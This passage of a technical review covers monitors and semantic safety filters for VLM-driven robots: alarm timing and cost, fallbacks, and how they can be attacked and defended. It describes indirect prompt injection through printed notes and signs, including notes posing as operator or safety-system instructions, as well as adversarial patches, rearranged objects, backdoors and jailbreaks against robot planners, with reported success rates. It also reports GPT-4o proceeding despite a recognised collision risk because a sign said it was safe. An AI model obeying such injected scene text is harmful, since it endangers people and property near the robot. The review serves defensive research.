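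On a real arm with the policy π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached a balanced accuracy of 91% on unfamiliar cube tasks and 97% on unfamiliar kitchen tasks. This is good evidence that a policy's internal vectors can be used to detect failure. But the training labels record whether the task failed, not whether the robot did harm. If the arm carries a full mug over the laptop and puts it down in the right place, the episode counts as a success, and the detector learns that this motion is normal. A VLM given the safety rule could at least recognise the problem.

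### Warnings before a robot gets too close

A useful monitor has to recognise danger before it arrives. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can do this, using 34,912 recorded images from three mobile robots. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision). Each model used the latest 2 to 32 images to classify the situation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In half of the tests, it also received the robot's motion and laser distance data.

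The most accurate configuration, Qwen with images only, was right 73% of the time, barely better than the 72% it would have scored by answering "safe" for every image. No configuration recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe images.

The models did better at anticipating danger. Farooq and colleagues counted the label "potentially unsafe" as a warning and checked when it appeared before each of 86 unsafe events. They considered a warning actionable if it left enough time to react and brake, plus a safety margin, but no more than 5 s beyond that. The table shows the configuration with the most actionable warnings and one of the two that tied for warning before the most events.

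| Outcome | InternVL, 2 images | InternVL, 6 images |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable warning | 19 | 18 |
| Too early | 49 | 51 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 |
| No warning | 7 | 2 |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 98% of the events, but only 21% of the warnings were actionable. The 98% figure is weak evidence that the model can predict the events, because a model that called every image potentially unsafe would also warn before each one. This configuration classified only 54% of all images correctly. An early warning can still be useful if the robot responds by slowing down, but a robot that stopped at every warning would make little progress.

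InternVL's confidence didn't help identify the bad predictions either. With 26 or more images and no sensor data, its average confidence was higher when it was wrong than when it was right. Filtering out its low-confidence predictions would therefore have removed mostly correct ones.

These results provide little evidence about how well VLMs recognise semantic hazards, because the labels were based mainly on the distance to people and obstacles, which a laser scanner can measure directly. None of the labels depended on a wet floor or a hot stove. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. The tests used recordings, so warnings could not change what the robot did.

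### Why detection accuracy is not enough

A monitor can distinguish failures from successes perfectly and still be useless if it does so too late. In *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), every failed episode was one in which a simulated arm ran out of time after 220 steps. Because failed episodes were longer, a score that only counted elapsed steps separated them from successes perfectly on held-out data, but the count became conclusive only when the episode could no longer be saved.

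RESCUE instead tests the effect of intervening. At regular points in an episode, the software saves the complete state of the simulator and the policy. It later restores each state repeatedly and either lets the policy continue or starts a fallback. Small random disturbances make the runs differ. A state counts as recoverable with a given response if enough runs with that response succeed, and the last such state marks the latest useful moment for an alarm. The main criterion is an estimated success rate of at least 50%, and the estimate is cautious because many states had only four runs. The team ran 128,340 of these continuations from 1,562 episodes with two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

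The fallback was a fixed script that froze the arm, lowered and released any object it was holding, raised the arm and returned control to the policy. Of 66 failed episodes with OpenVLA-OFT on varied versions of the tasks, 14 contained a state from which the policy could recover by continuing, and 33 contained one from which it could recover if the script ran first. With the script, the median last step at which recovery was still possible moved from 44 to 64, so whether an alarm is late depends on the fallback it triggers.

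When the policy simply continued, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms too late, after the last recoverable state, among failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable state. Randomly timed alarms also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures with OpenVLA-OFT, because the chance to recover usually ended early. Late alarms therefore cannot be blamed on the monitor without a comparison to random timing.

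### The price of a false alarm

If an alarm makes the robot stop and start the task again, a correct alarm saves the rest of a failed attempt, and a false one throws away an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which the two effects cancel out:

f* = p/(1 − p) · d · c(T − t) / (Δ + C)

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, T is the length of a failed attempt, t is the time of the alarm and c is the cost of one step. Δ is the cost of an unnecessary reset, minus the time saved by ending the attempt early, and C is the expected cost of completing the task from a new start. All costs are in units of one reset, and a typical successful attempt costs 0.1.

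One monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had barely moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of attempts failed. The monitor flagged 88% of these failures, on average at step 133 of 220, which saved 0.09 resets per detected failure. The denominator was 1.24. The formula then gives

f* = 0.159 × 0.88 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The team set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new episodes was 7.25%, which made using the monitor worse than never intervening. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate below about 3% to do better than never intervening.

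Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, results on five conventional measures of accuracy and timing were favourable to the monitors in 61 of 75 judgements. However, no combination clearly reduced the cost compared with never intervening. Triggering the script instead of a reset made the extra cost 3 to 13 times smaller, but still gave no clear saving in the two main test conditions. Monitors were more useful when the policy was worse, and one did reduce the cost with a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of attempts.

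This pessimistic result applies to failures that only waste time. Spilling coffee on a laptop does more harm than forcing a reset, and the formula can include that harm by adding a term, H, to the time saved. Suppose 1% of attempts fail. With the step costs above, a detector that catches every failure could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.2% and still be worth using if failures only waste time. If each failure also causes damage worth ten resets, and the alarm comes in time to prevent it, that limit rises to about 9%. The right threshold therefore depends on the hazard, and should differ between a dropped sponge and a burning pan.

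Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues did not test a VLM monitor. Their method would suit one, but it needs a simulator that can restore an exact state and reproduce the hazard. Rigid blocks are easy to simulate this way, but liquids and people's reactions are much harder.

### Choosing the fallback

A model can be good at detecting dangerous states but poor at choosing safe actions in them. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) trained models called critics to predict whether a simulated arm was about to break a safety limit, such as pushing an object it should leave alone. The critics ranked a random dangerous case above a random safe one 78% to 86% of the time. When they had to rank 16 possible actions from the same state, this fell to about 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A critic that wasn't given the proposed action detected danger as well as any other, so the 78% to 86%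 scores mostly reflect how risky the state is.

Bolla used an exact copy of the simulator to test the policy π0.5's actions before the arm executed them. On a set of long tasks, this raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94%, although task success fell from 88% to 83%. In about 43% of the states where the policy's first choice was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the policy was safe either. The filter then tried two simple fallbacks, lifting the arm straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object. These fallbacks alone, without ranking the policy's alternatives, achieved most of the improvement. No real robot has an exact copy of its surroundings, but the result suggests that a few well-tested fallbacks can be more useful than many alternative actions from the policy.

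Even a simple fallback can do harm. In two of RESCUE's tests with weakened policies, the script reduced the number of failed episodes with a recoverable state, from 50 to 43 out of 51 in one test and from 51 to 41 out of 87 in the other. Releasing the object is sensible for a block that the gripper holds badly, but not for a mug of coffee in mid-air. Stopping is also risky, since the arm may brake above the keyboard and spill the coffee.

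Where a mobile robot stops matters as much as whether it stops. A robot that halts in a doorway blocks the way out, which is most dangerous when smoke caused the alarm, because people may be trying to leave through that door. An engineer can prevent this by letting the robot pass through doorways but not end a fallback in one. AESOP's controller could enforce this rule, since every fallback trajectory has to end in an approved region. A robot halfway through the door would then back out or continue to the other side, unless a person in its path forced it to stop. The building's map can show where the doors are, so the rule would work even if the VLM failed to recognise the doorway.

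## Deliberate manipulation of the model that supplies the constraints

If a vision-language model determines which objects need protection, a printed note beside the laptop may be enough to change its output, and the filter will enforce the result. Ordinary recognition errors happen wherever the model is weak, but an attacker can choose the object and the moment. In the earlier example, a missing column put the mug over the keyboard in only 2% of scenes because most paths didn't pass over it, but an attacker would pick a laptop in the mug's path.

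### What an attacker can change

The examples in this table are illustrations, not reported attacks.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Effect on the inferred safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the scene | A note says that the laptop is waterproof | Column removed |
| Text in the scene | A book carries the label "laptop" | Column moved to the book |
| Look of an object | A pattern on the laptop hides half of it from the detector | Column shrunk |
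| Arrangement of objects | Papers cover the laptop | Column removed or shrunk |
| Instruction | A stranger tells the robot to stay 3 m from the desk | Constraint added that blocks the task |
| Training data | The model has learned to call any laptop with a certain sticker a book | Column removed when the sticker is in view |

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) separates direct injection, in which the attacker alters the task instruction, from indirect injection, in which text reaches the model through the robot's observations. Verifying who gave the instruction doesn't help against indirect injection, because the instruction is genuine. Safety filters are open to both kinds of attack, since Feng and colleagues' system builds its constraints from instructions and CORE infers them from camera images.

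Manipulated training data can create a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when a trigger is present. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers often train robot policies on demonstrations from unvetted sources. A VLM fine-tuned to propose constraints would have the same weakness.

### How the filter enforces the altered set

Suppose the mug is 5 cm from the true edge of the laptop's column and α(h) = 2h, so the filter lets it approach at up to 0.1 m/s. If an attack shrinks the column by 15 cm, the filter calculates h = 0.20 m and allows up to 0.4 m/s. The mug can then cross the true edge at 0.3 m/s while the logged h is still positive, at 0.15 m.

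By adding a false constraint, an attacker could use the filter to move the arm as well as block it. If a false region suddenly covers the gripper to a depth of 20 cm, the barrier condition requires the gripper to leave at 0.4 m/s or faster, even if the nominal command is to stand still.

### Misleading signs

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a readable sign made a VLM give the answer the attacker wanted. The attacker could query the model in advance and knew its task prompt, but had no access to its weights or the vehicle's software. The table shows results on images the team had not used to prepare the signs. Each cell gives the rate without a sign, then with one.

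| Task | What the VLM does | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing of a drone | Judges which roof is safe | 0%, 71% | 22%, 52% |
| Search for a particular car | Confirms which detected car fits the description | 0%, 91% | 15%, 67% |
| Driving | Chooses the manoeuvre | 2%, 82% | 33%, 51% |

The landing task is most like supplying a constraint, because the sign made the VLM treat a crowded roof as safe. The car search resembles grounding, and the same error in a filter would attach a region to the wrong object. The driving test attacked a planner.

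The team also tested printed signs on a small robotic car with another vehicle in its way. GPT-4o output a command to proceed for about 90% of images with a sign, compared with 4% without one. In one answer, it identified a collision risk but still chose to proceed because the sign suggested that it was safe, which shows that a model can discard a constraint even after recognising the hazard.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, attacked VLM planners for sorting fruit and vegetables into baskets. They placed printed notes in a real workspace, photographed it, and asked each VLM for a plan, but did not move the arm. The notes changed the plan as intended in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never produced the intended change. Each model had 1,800 attack trials, but these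 were ten repeats of 180 combinations, so they provide less information than 1,800 independent trials would.

Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from an operator, a safety procedure or the control system succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o, depending on how the team worded the robot's command. In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, so the models had read the notes and followed them. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's lower rate mainly to its attending less to the notes, so it may still be vulnerable to more conspicuous ones.

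They also found that notes rewriting the sorting rule had no effect when the command only named a destination. When the command stated the rule, the notes succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. A model that supplies constraints to a semantic filter often works from general written rules, so it may have the same weakness, but the experiment didn't test such a model.

### Altered objects and arrangements

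An attack on an object's appearance doesn't need readable text. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that printed patches in the camera's view reduce a policy's task success and cause unexpected movements. The patches in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) disrupt the link between the nouns in an instruction and the objects in the image. The attacks in both papers target policies, but a filter that has to find "laptop" in an image also depends on matching nouns to objects.

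In *EnvTrap* (2026), Liu, Lei and colleagues changed only the positions of objects already in the scene. For example, if a robot was told to clear a desk, they might place a heavy object on top of the item it was about to remove. The rearrangements raised the rate of hazardous actions to an average of 83.4% across five policies. In control scenes, the team moved the same objects without creating the hazard, to separate the hazard's effect from that of an unfamiliar layout.

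These were also attacks on policies, but the team separately asked models to predict the consequences of an action, which a model that supplies constraints must also do. The models' accuracy was close to chance, while people did well. After fine-tuning on such scenes, a Qwen3-VL-8B model that checked each proposed action cut the rate of hazardous outcomes by an average of 76 percentage points in simulation.

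### How far attacks on planners carry over

None of these studies attacked a complete semantic safety filter, and the success rates against planners don't estimate how often an attacker could remove a constraint. A planner is prompted to carry out a task, so a note that changes the task can change the plan. The model that supplies constraints is prompted to list hazards, and the same note might not affect that list. If so, the laptop's column stays in place and the filter stops the hijacked planner from carrying the mug over the laptop.

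This protection weakens if both models receive the same image, because a single note could redirect the plan and remove the constraint. It is weaker still in KNOWS, the filter by Park and colleagues, which derives its list of obstacles from the policy's own attention. A patch that draws the policy's attention to a wine glass could also take the glass off the list.

The rates also come from models older than the leading ones of October 2026, so they don't show how a current model would respond.

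### Core constraints that the model can only tighten

The most dependable defence is the fixed core of constraints, as long as the model's output can tighten it but never relax it. Let C be the core safe set and M the set that the model's output allows. The filter enforces

Ŝ = C ∩ M

The filter allows only states that both the core and the model permit, so even a fully compromised model can't add a state that the core forbids. It also uses the lower of the two speed limits, the larger buffer and the smaller α. Chen and Chandra's AlphaAdj already works this way for α, because the VLM's score can only lower it from a cap based on geometry and motion.

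KNOWS breaks the rule by exempting the policy's apparent target from collision avoidance. An arm has to touch what it picks up, so some exemption is unavoidable. A core limit on contact speed and force would at least reduce the harm if KNOWS exempts the wrong object.

The rule has a second limitation. If an attacker removes the laptop's column, M no longer excludes the air above the keyboard and Ŝ falls back to C. Then only core rules, such as a tilt limit for every held object, protect the laptop.

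An attacker can also use tightening to stop the robot, since M can exclude everything. To prevent false regions from making the arm move, an engineer can let model-supplied constraints veto motion but never require it. The arm would then stand still inside any excluded region, whether false or real. Under the same rule, a mobile robot would no longer retreat from a forklift unless a core constraint made it move.

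The software must compare each new answer with the core, not with the previous answer, because if every answer could only tighten the last one, old constraints would accumulate until the robot couldn't move. But if the model can withdraw its own constraints, an attacker who controls its answers can withdraw them too. Withdrawal therefore needs either a person's approval or separate evidence, such as a depth measurement showing that the object has gone.

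### Treating text in the scene as data

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three simple defences against their notes. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Prompt to ignore instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second query that checks the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
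| Masking all detected text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking worked best, but it would also hide a wet-floor sign or the label on a bottle of bleach. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured this drawback with an image-editing system, where a filter that removed all embedded instructions stopped every helpful one as well as every misleading one. In their tests on a real robot arm, an unprotected GPT-4o both ignored a handwritten warning that the paint on a toy was wet and refused a legitimate task because of a phrase in a nearby artwork.

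Their alternative uses one model call to transcribe the text, another to judge whether it is a legitimate warning, and a third to plan. In tests of image editing and robot manipulation, misleading text succeeded in 2.5% of cases on average, while most models still followed more than 95% of helpful cues. Three calls in sequence would take about 13 s with a model as slow as CORE's. The defence was much weaker in image-editing tests where the attacker had full access to the model and could alter every pixel, with misleading content succeeding in 34% to 56% of cases. Such precise changes are harder to make in a physical scene.

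A simpler policy for text is to apply the tighten-only rule, so that a sign can add a constraint but never remove one. A "wet paint" sign would then keep the gripper away from the toy, while a "safe to land" sign on a crowded roof would have no effect. A false warning could still block the robot, and the policy does not protect against patches or rearranged objects.

### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which protects against malicious instructions by separating trusted rules from the untrusted plan. A designer writes general rules, such as not to harm anyone. While the robot works, a "root-of-trust" LLM applies these rules to a map of objects and regions and writes the resulting constraints in temporal logic. This LLM never receives the user's prompt. A separate program then checks the planner's proposed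 actions against the constraints and replaces any plan that violates them with behaviour that satisfies them.

The team tested RoboGuard with jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The planner used GPT-4o, and the 70 harmful requests included blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. In simulation, the strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard made the unguarded planner produce unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3% and still allowed every safe task. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state and adapt the prompts to it, the rate rose to 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 attacks.

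These attacks targeted the planner. The proof shows that the final plan satisfies the inferred constraints whatever the planner proposes, but it doesn't show that those constraints are right. The remaining failures occurred when the root-of-trust LLM omitted a necessary constraint, for example because it didn't classify a hammer as a possible weapon. Removing step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate in one set of environments from 4.3% to 12.8%.

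Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a severely compromised map would cause safety failures. Keeping the user's prompt away from the trusted LLM doesn't protect against someone relabelling a laptop, because the wrong name reaches the LLM through the map.

RoboGuard did less well in an independent test. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave a GPT-4o planner 300 unsafe household instructions under five kinds of attack. Harm occurred in 48% of episodes without RoboGuard and 24% with it. RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of the unsafe episodes, so its recorded interventions can't explain the whole drop of 24 percentage points. The hazards also differed from those in the original tests and included fires, electric shocks and poisoning. The gap between the two studies is a reason to test a guardrail on the hazards of the place where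 the robot will work.

In the same benchmark, two other guardrails did worse when they received a camera image as well as text. One of them, EMBGuard, missed 33% of attacks when it checked the instruction alone and 64% when it also had the image.

### Agreement between sensors and models

A filter can require several sources to agree before it removes a constraint. An attacker trying to remove the laptop's column then has to fool all of them, although fooling one may be enough to add a false constraint.

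Using different models gives less protection against text that they can all read than against pixel changes tailored to one model. Chang and colleagues found that pixel changes tailored to one VLM succeeded in over 85% of cases against that model, but in at most 14% against a second and about 1% against a third. In Samarakoon and colleagues' tests, one readable note succeeded in 80% of trials on average across all three models.

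Several different physical sensors are harder to fool at once than a single sensor. A note can't change the weight of a full mug in the gripper or the temperature of a stove. These sensors can confirm some of the facts behind a rule, but they can't supply the rule itself. A scale, for example, can't show that laptops need protection from water.

Taking images from several viewpoints helps against a patch that works from only one angle. *SoK* (2026), a survey of robot security, describes an attack called PI3D that places text on objects so that the text remains effective while the camera moves. Using several viewpoints is less useful against this attack.

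### Alarms for vanished constraints

If the constraint for a laptop on a desk vanishes while depth data still show an object of the same shape in the same place, the software can keep the old column and raise an alarm. It should accept the removal only if the sensors detected the object moving or have a clear view of the empty space. The same check can detect a column that suddenly shrinks or jumps to a neighbouring object.

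This doesn't help if the misleading note was there before the robot first saw the laptop, because no constraint ever existed. Some legitimate changes, such as a stove cooling down, also don't show up in the depth data. Ordinary labelling errors would trigger the alarm too, and if it sounds many times a day, people will probably start to ignore it.

### Why calibration doesn't protect against an attacker

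Conformal prediction assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. An attacker breaks this assumption by deliberately choosing cases the model fails on. A 5% miss rate on ordinary scenes means such cases exist, and someone who can query the model in advance can look for them.

Calibration on ordinary data can miss a model's vulnerability to attack. In Samarakoon and colleagues' control trials, which placed a harmless note on the table, none of the three models made the targeted error in 90 trials each. Calibrating on those scenes would not have revealed that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 27% of the time. In the RoboGuard experiments, the unguarded planner produced unsafe plans for 1.3% of plainly worded harmful requests and 92.3% of those rewritten by the strongest attack. A backdoor can be even harder to detect, because the model may pass every calibration case that lacks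 the trigger.

Feldman and colleagues' bound for changed conditions leads to the same conclusion. If every attacked scene is of a kind that never occurs in the calibration data, the difference d between the calibration and attack conditions is 1. With 25 cases and a 5% limit, the guaranteed coverage is then below zero, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Adding known attacks to the calibration data helps only if future attackers use them in similar proportions. When GPT-4o was prompted to ignore instructions in the scene, attacks succeeded in 6.7% of trials on average, but two of the 20 notes still worked every time when the command stated the sorting rule. Because an attacker would use one of those two, a security test should report the success rate of the best attack found, including attacks adapted to the defence, as well as the average.

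## Human confirmation and correction of constraints

A person in the room may know things that a camera can't show, such as whether a rug is expensive. Some systems therefore let people add constraints while the robot is working, or make the robot ask before it acts. A correction helps only if the person notices the problem and the correction reaches the filter in time.

### Adding a constraint while the robot drives

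In Santos and colleagues' system, a person can tell a mobile robot "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape" at any point during a task. The command changes the filter in four steps:

1. OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, receives the camera image and all the person's commands so far. It returns boxes around the matching parts of the image.
2. The software uses depth data to project these boxes onto the floor, leaving out pixels beyond a set distance from the robot.
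3. It adds the resulting area to the failure set, which already contains the walls and other obstacles on the map.
4. It updates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, starting from the previous solution. A new region usually changes the values only in its surroundings, so this is much faster than starting again.

The team compared four versions of the robot. Two used only the obstacles on the map, and two also used the constraints from language. In each pair, one had a reachability filter and the other relied on its path planner to avoid the obstacles.

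| Constraints | Filter | Home gym (simulated) | Hallway with rug (simulated) | Caution tape (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | No | Entered forbidden area | Entered forbidden area | Entered forbidden area |
| Map only | Yes | Entered forbidden area | Entered forbidden area | Not tested |
| Map and language | No | Collided | Entered forbidden area | Collided |
| Map and language | Yes | Obeyed all constraints | Obeyed all constraints | Obeyed all constraints |

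The third row shows why the filter matters. That robot also had the language constraints, but its planner couldn't find a way around the new region, and the robot either hit an obstacle or drove through the region. The real robot took longer to reach its goal with the filter, 26 s compared with 18 s when it cut through the taped area. The table gives one outcome per scene, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

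Wording mattered less in the hallway than in the gym, where "exercise station" had produced a region four times too large. "Carpet", "rug" and "expensive rug" all produced an area close to the true one. Unlike an exercise station, whose limits people could disagree about, a rug has a visible edge.

Santos and colleagues also varied when the person gave the spoken command. In the gym, updating the value function took 3 s. The filter kept the robot out of the forbidden area when the command came 6 or 9 s into the drive. At 12 s it was too late to avoid the area completely, and the filter could only steer the robot out as fast as possible. Without a filter, the planner failed even when the command came at 9 s.

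The simulated robot had to move at between 0.1 and 1 m/s, so it couldn't stop while the filter updated and could travel up to 3 m in that time. The real robot could stop, and where stopping is safe, a robot could halt as soon as it receives a new constraint and resume when the filter is ready. This would add a delay of about 3 s per command.

### When a question is worth its cost

A person who has to speak up must be watching. The alternative is for the robot to ask, but each question interrupts someone. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, calculate when the interruption is worthwhile for a robot that has failed at a task and has to find the cause. They measure costs in retries: 1 for the right repair, 11 for a wrong repair followed by the right one, and 3 for a question. Their simulated person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15%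 of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should therefore ask if p is below about 0.59.

The same reasoning applies to a constraint. Let p be the probability that the space above a laptop really needs protection. Suppose a question carries a penalty of 1, an unnecessary detour 3 and a spill 300, and that the mug will cross the laptop if the filter has no constraint. The average penalty is then 3(1 − p) for enforcing the constraint without asking and 300p for leaving it out. If people always answer correctly, asking has the lowest average penalty for any p between 0.3% and 67%. Above 67%, the arm should take the detour without asking.

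But if people wrongly dismiss 5% of needed constraints, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 15p, and the upper limit falls from 67% to 11%. A robot that is fairly sure about a serious hazard should therefore not invite people to overrule it. If the loss from a detour is smaller than the loss from the question itself, the robot should never ask whether it can skip the detour.

A robot can sometimes use another sensor instead of asking a person. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, a classifier using force data identified why the gripper had dropped an object with 99% accuracy, but accuracy from images never exceeded 55%. Similarly, a robot could weigh a mug in its gripper rather than ask whether it is empty.

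### KnowNo

These calculations need a reliable value of p, and a language model's own confidence may be far off. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, a robot is told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction is ambiguous, and choosing the metal bowl could start a fire.

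KnowNo first prompts an LLM to write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and adds option E, "an option not listed here". The LLM then answers the multiple-choice question, and the software reads the probability the LLM assigns to each letter. A threshold calibrated on 400 labelled cases determines which options remain. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose, and the person can stop the robot if none of the options is right. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo gives each sequence of steps a single score, as Sundarsingh and colleagues later did for sentences.

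The next table shows tests on real robots. The "simple set" baseline adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a fixed threshold. The team tuned this threshold to give the same planning success as KnowNo in simulation.

| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, 75% target | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
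| Sorting toy food, 75% target | Simple set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, 75% target | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% target | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% target | Simple set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% target | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer questions than the baseline, but 92% of trials in the sorting task still included at least one question. Calibration makes up for a weaker model by having the robot ask more often. When GPT-3.5 replaced PaLM-2L as the LLM for the kitchen tasks, planning success stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks with a question rose to 86%.

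The guarantee assumes that the text given to the LLM lists the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen step, and that the person answers faithfully. In the kitchen results, 87% of plans were correct but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because it could not always carry out the chosen step. For a semantic filter, the first assumption is the most worrying, because the robot won't ask about a laptop that is missing from the text.

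### Asking about the task or about the robot's ability

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) drop KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any action it chooses. Their system samples ten possible motions from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each with a learned world model, and has a VLM describe the outcomes in words. A second VLM compares the descriptions with the instruction. Conformal prediction then leaves a set of options, which can include "none of the above". If one motion remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy can't do the task, and the robot asks the person to take over the controls.

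A VLM can be overconfident when all the sampled motions look alike. Suppose the instruction is to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side", and all ten motions use the right-hand hole. A VLM asked directly tends to approve them. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list the instruction's possible meanings and give each a probability. If it gives a 10% chance that the user is left-handed, it assigns that 10% to "none of the above". Ordinary step-by-step reasoning worked less well because it often led the robot to ask about nearly every instruction.

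The team calibrated on 80 instructions and tested on 40, half of them ambiguous. On the real arm, asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the same approach without calibration, a difference of only three trials in 20. People had to intervene in 5 to 6% of time steps, compared with 16 to 26% for a method that requested help whenever several copies of the policy disagreed.

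*INSIGHT* (2025) trains a network to request help for a vision-language-action model based on how uncertain the model is about each token of its output. The most reliable version needed detailed labels. *INSIGHT* uses conformal prediction as a baseline and concludes that policies acting over many steps need methods designed for them.

### Models' own decisions to ask

A simpler approach is to tell the model to ask the user when it is unsure. Feng and colleagues do this with GPT-4o, so the user can refine an ambiguous or conflicting rule in conversation before the filter enforces it. For "be careful near the stairs", for example, GPT-4o could ask how far away the robot should stay. This catches ambiguous wording, but a clear instruction can still be wrong or incomplete.

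Other models don't reliably ask at the right time. Pathak and Krishna tested six open VLMs with 7 to 16 billion parameters. Raising the penalty for a question from 1 to 10 retries should have made them stop asking, but none responded properly. Qwen2.5-VL asked in every episode at every penalty, and Llama 3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes, even when the penalty was low. Reported confidence was not informative either. On grasp failures, Qwen always reported 50%, while Cosmos-Reason2 always reported 100%, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined.

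Newer and larger models are not necessarily better at asking for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models placed pieces according to a partner's instructions. GPT-5 asked by far the most questions, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 asked too rarely to assess their timing. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands, and that a system that asked targeted questions produced results closer to what users wanted. The evaluation covered visual results, and the paper leaves robot motion to future work.

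A measure of success can also discourage useful questions. *PACT* (2026), which concerns robots that assist people over many steps, divides accuracy by one plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that never asks and is right 90% of the time scores 0.90, while one that asks at every second step and is always right scores 0.67. That may be sensible for fetching tools, but if one in ten errors damages a laptop, the robot that asks is the better choice despite its lower score.

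The wording of people's answers can also cause problems. In Pathak and Krishna's tests, a single answer raised the accuracy of four models to between 70% and 81%, about the same as the accuracy of the simulated person's answers. But those answers used the same words as the model's list of causes. When the team rephrased them as a person might, with sentences such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", Qwen's accuracy fell from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano's from 77% to 48%. The accuracy of the other two models hardly changed. For safety rules, a choice between buttons may therefore be more dependable than a free reply, provided one button means "none of these".

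### Adding and removing constraints

Adding a constraint mainly reduces the robot's performance. The software can therefore accept additions from almost anyone and choose the larger constrained region when in doubt, as long as nobody can use additions to make the robot move suddenly. A stop signal of the kind Feldman and colleagues collect also adds a constraint, and the person giving it doesn't have to name the hazard.

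Removing a constraint can unprotect objects the user didn't mean to include. If the user says "you can use the exercise station again" and the software selects a region four times too large, it may also unprotect a vase. When removing a constraint, the software should choose the smaller region, and it should do nothing if it can't tell which constraint the user means.

Santos and colleagues' update rule can only add to the failure set. If a user said "you can drive over the rug now", the detector would probably find the rug and mark it as forbidden again. Removing a region would also require care with the fast update, because it starts from the old value function, which is too pessimistic once the region is gone, and the result may still be too pessimistic. Feng and colleagues limit the length of their list of active rules but don't specify what happens when it is full. Deleting the oldest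 rule would remove a constraint that nobody asked to remove, so it would be safer to reject the new rule and tell the user.

A system that lets people remove constraints needs rules for who may request a removal, what it covers and when it ends. Adding a constraint mostly doesn't require such rules. For example, a homeowner can reasonably let the robot drive on their rug, but a visitor can't. If two people have asked the robot to stay off the rug, one of them shouldn't be able to cancel the other's request. Nobody should be able to remove core constraints, such as joint limits, by talking to the robot.

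Suppose a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee stops at a laptop, and the owner says, "It's fine, just go over the laptop." The narrowest reading of this permission covers only this mug, this laptop and this trip. It doesn't allow the arm to carry soup over the same laptop an hour later, or coffee over the laptop next to it. The permission could end when the arm puts down the mug, with a time limit in case that never happens. The original constraint should then return automatically.

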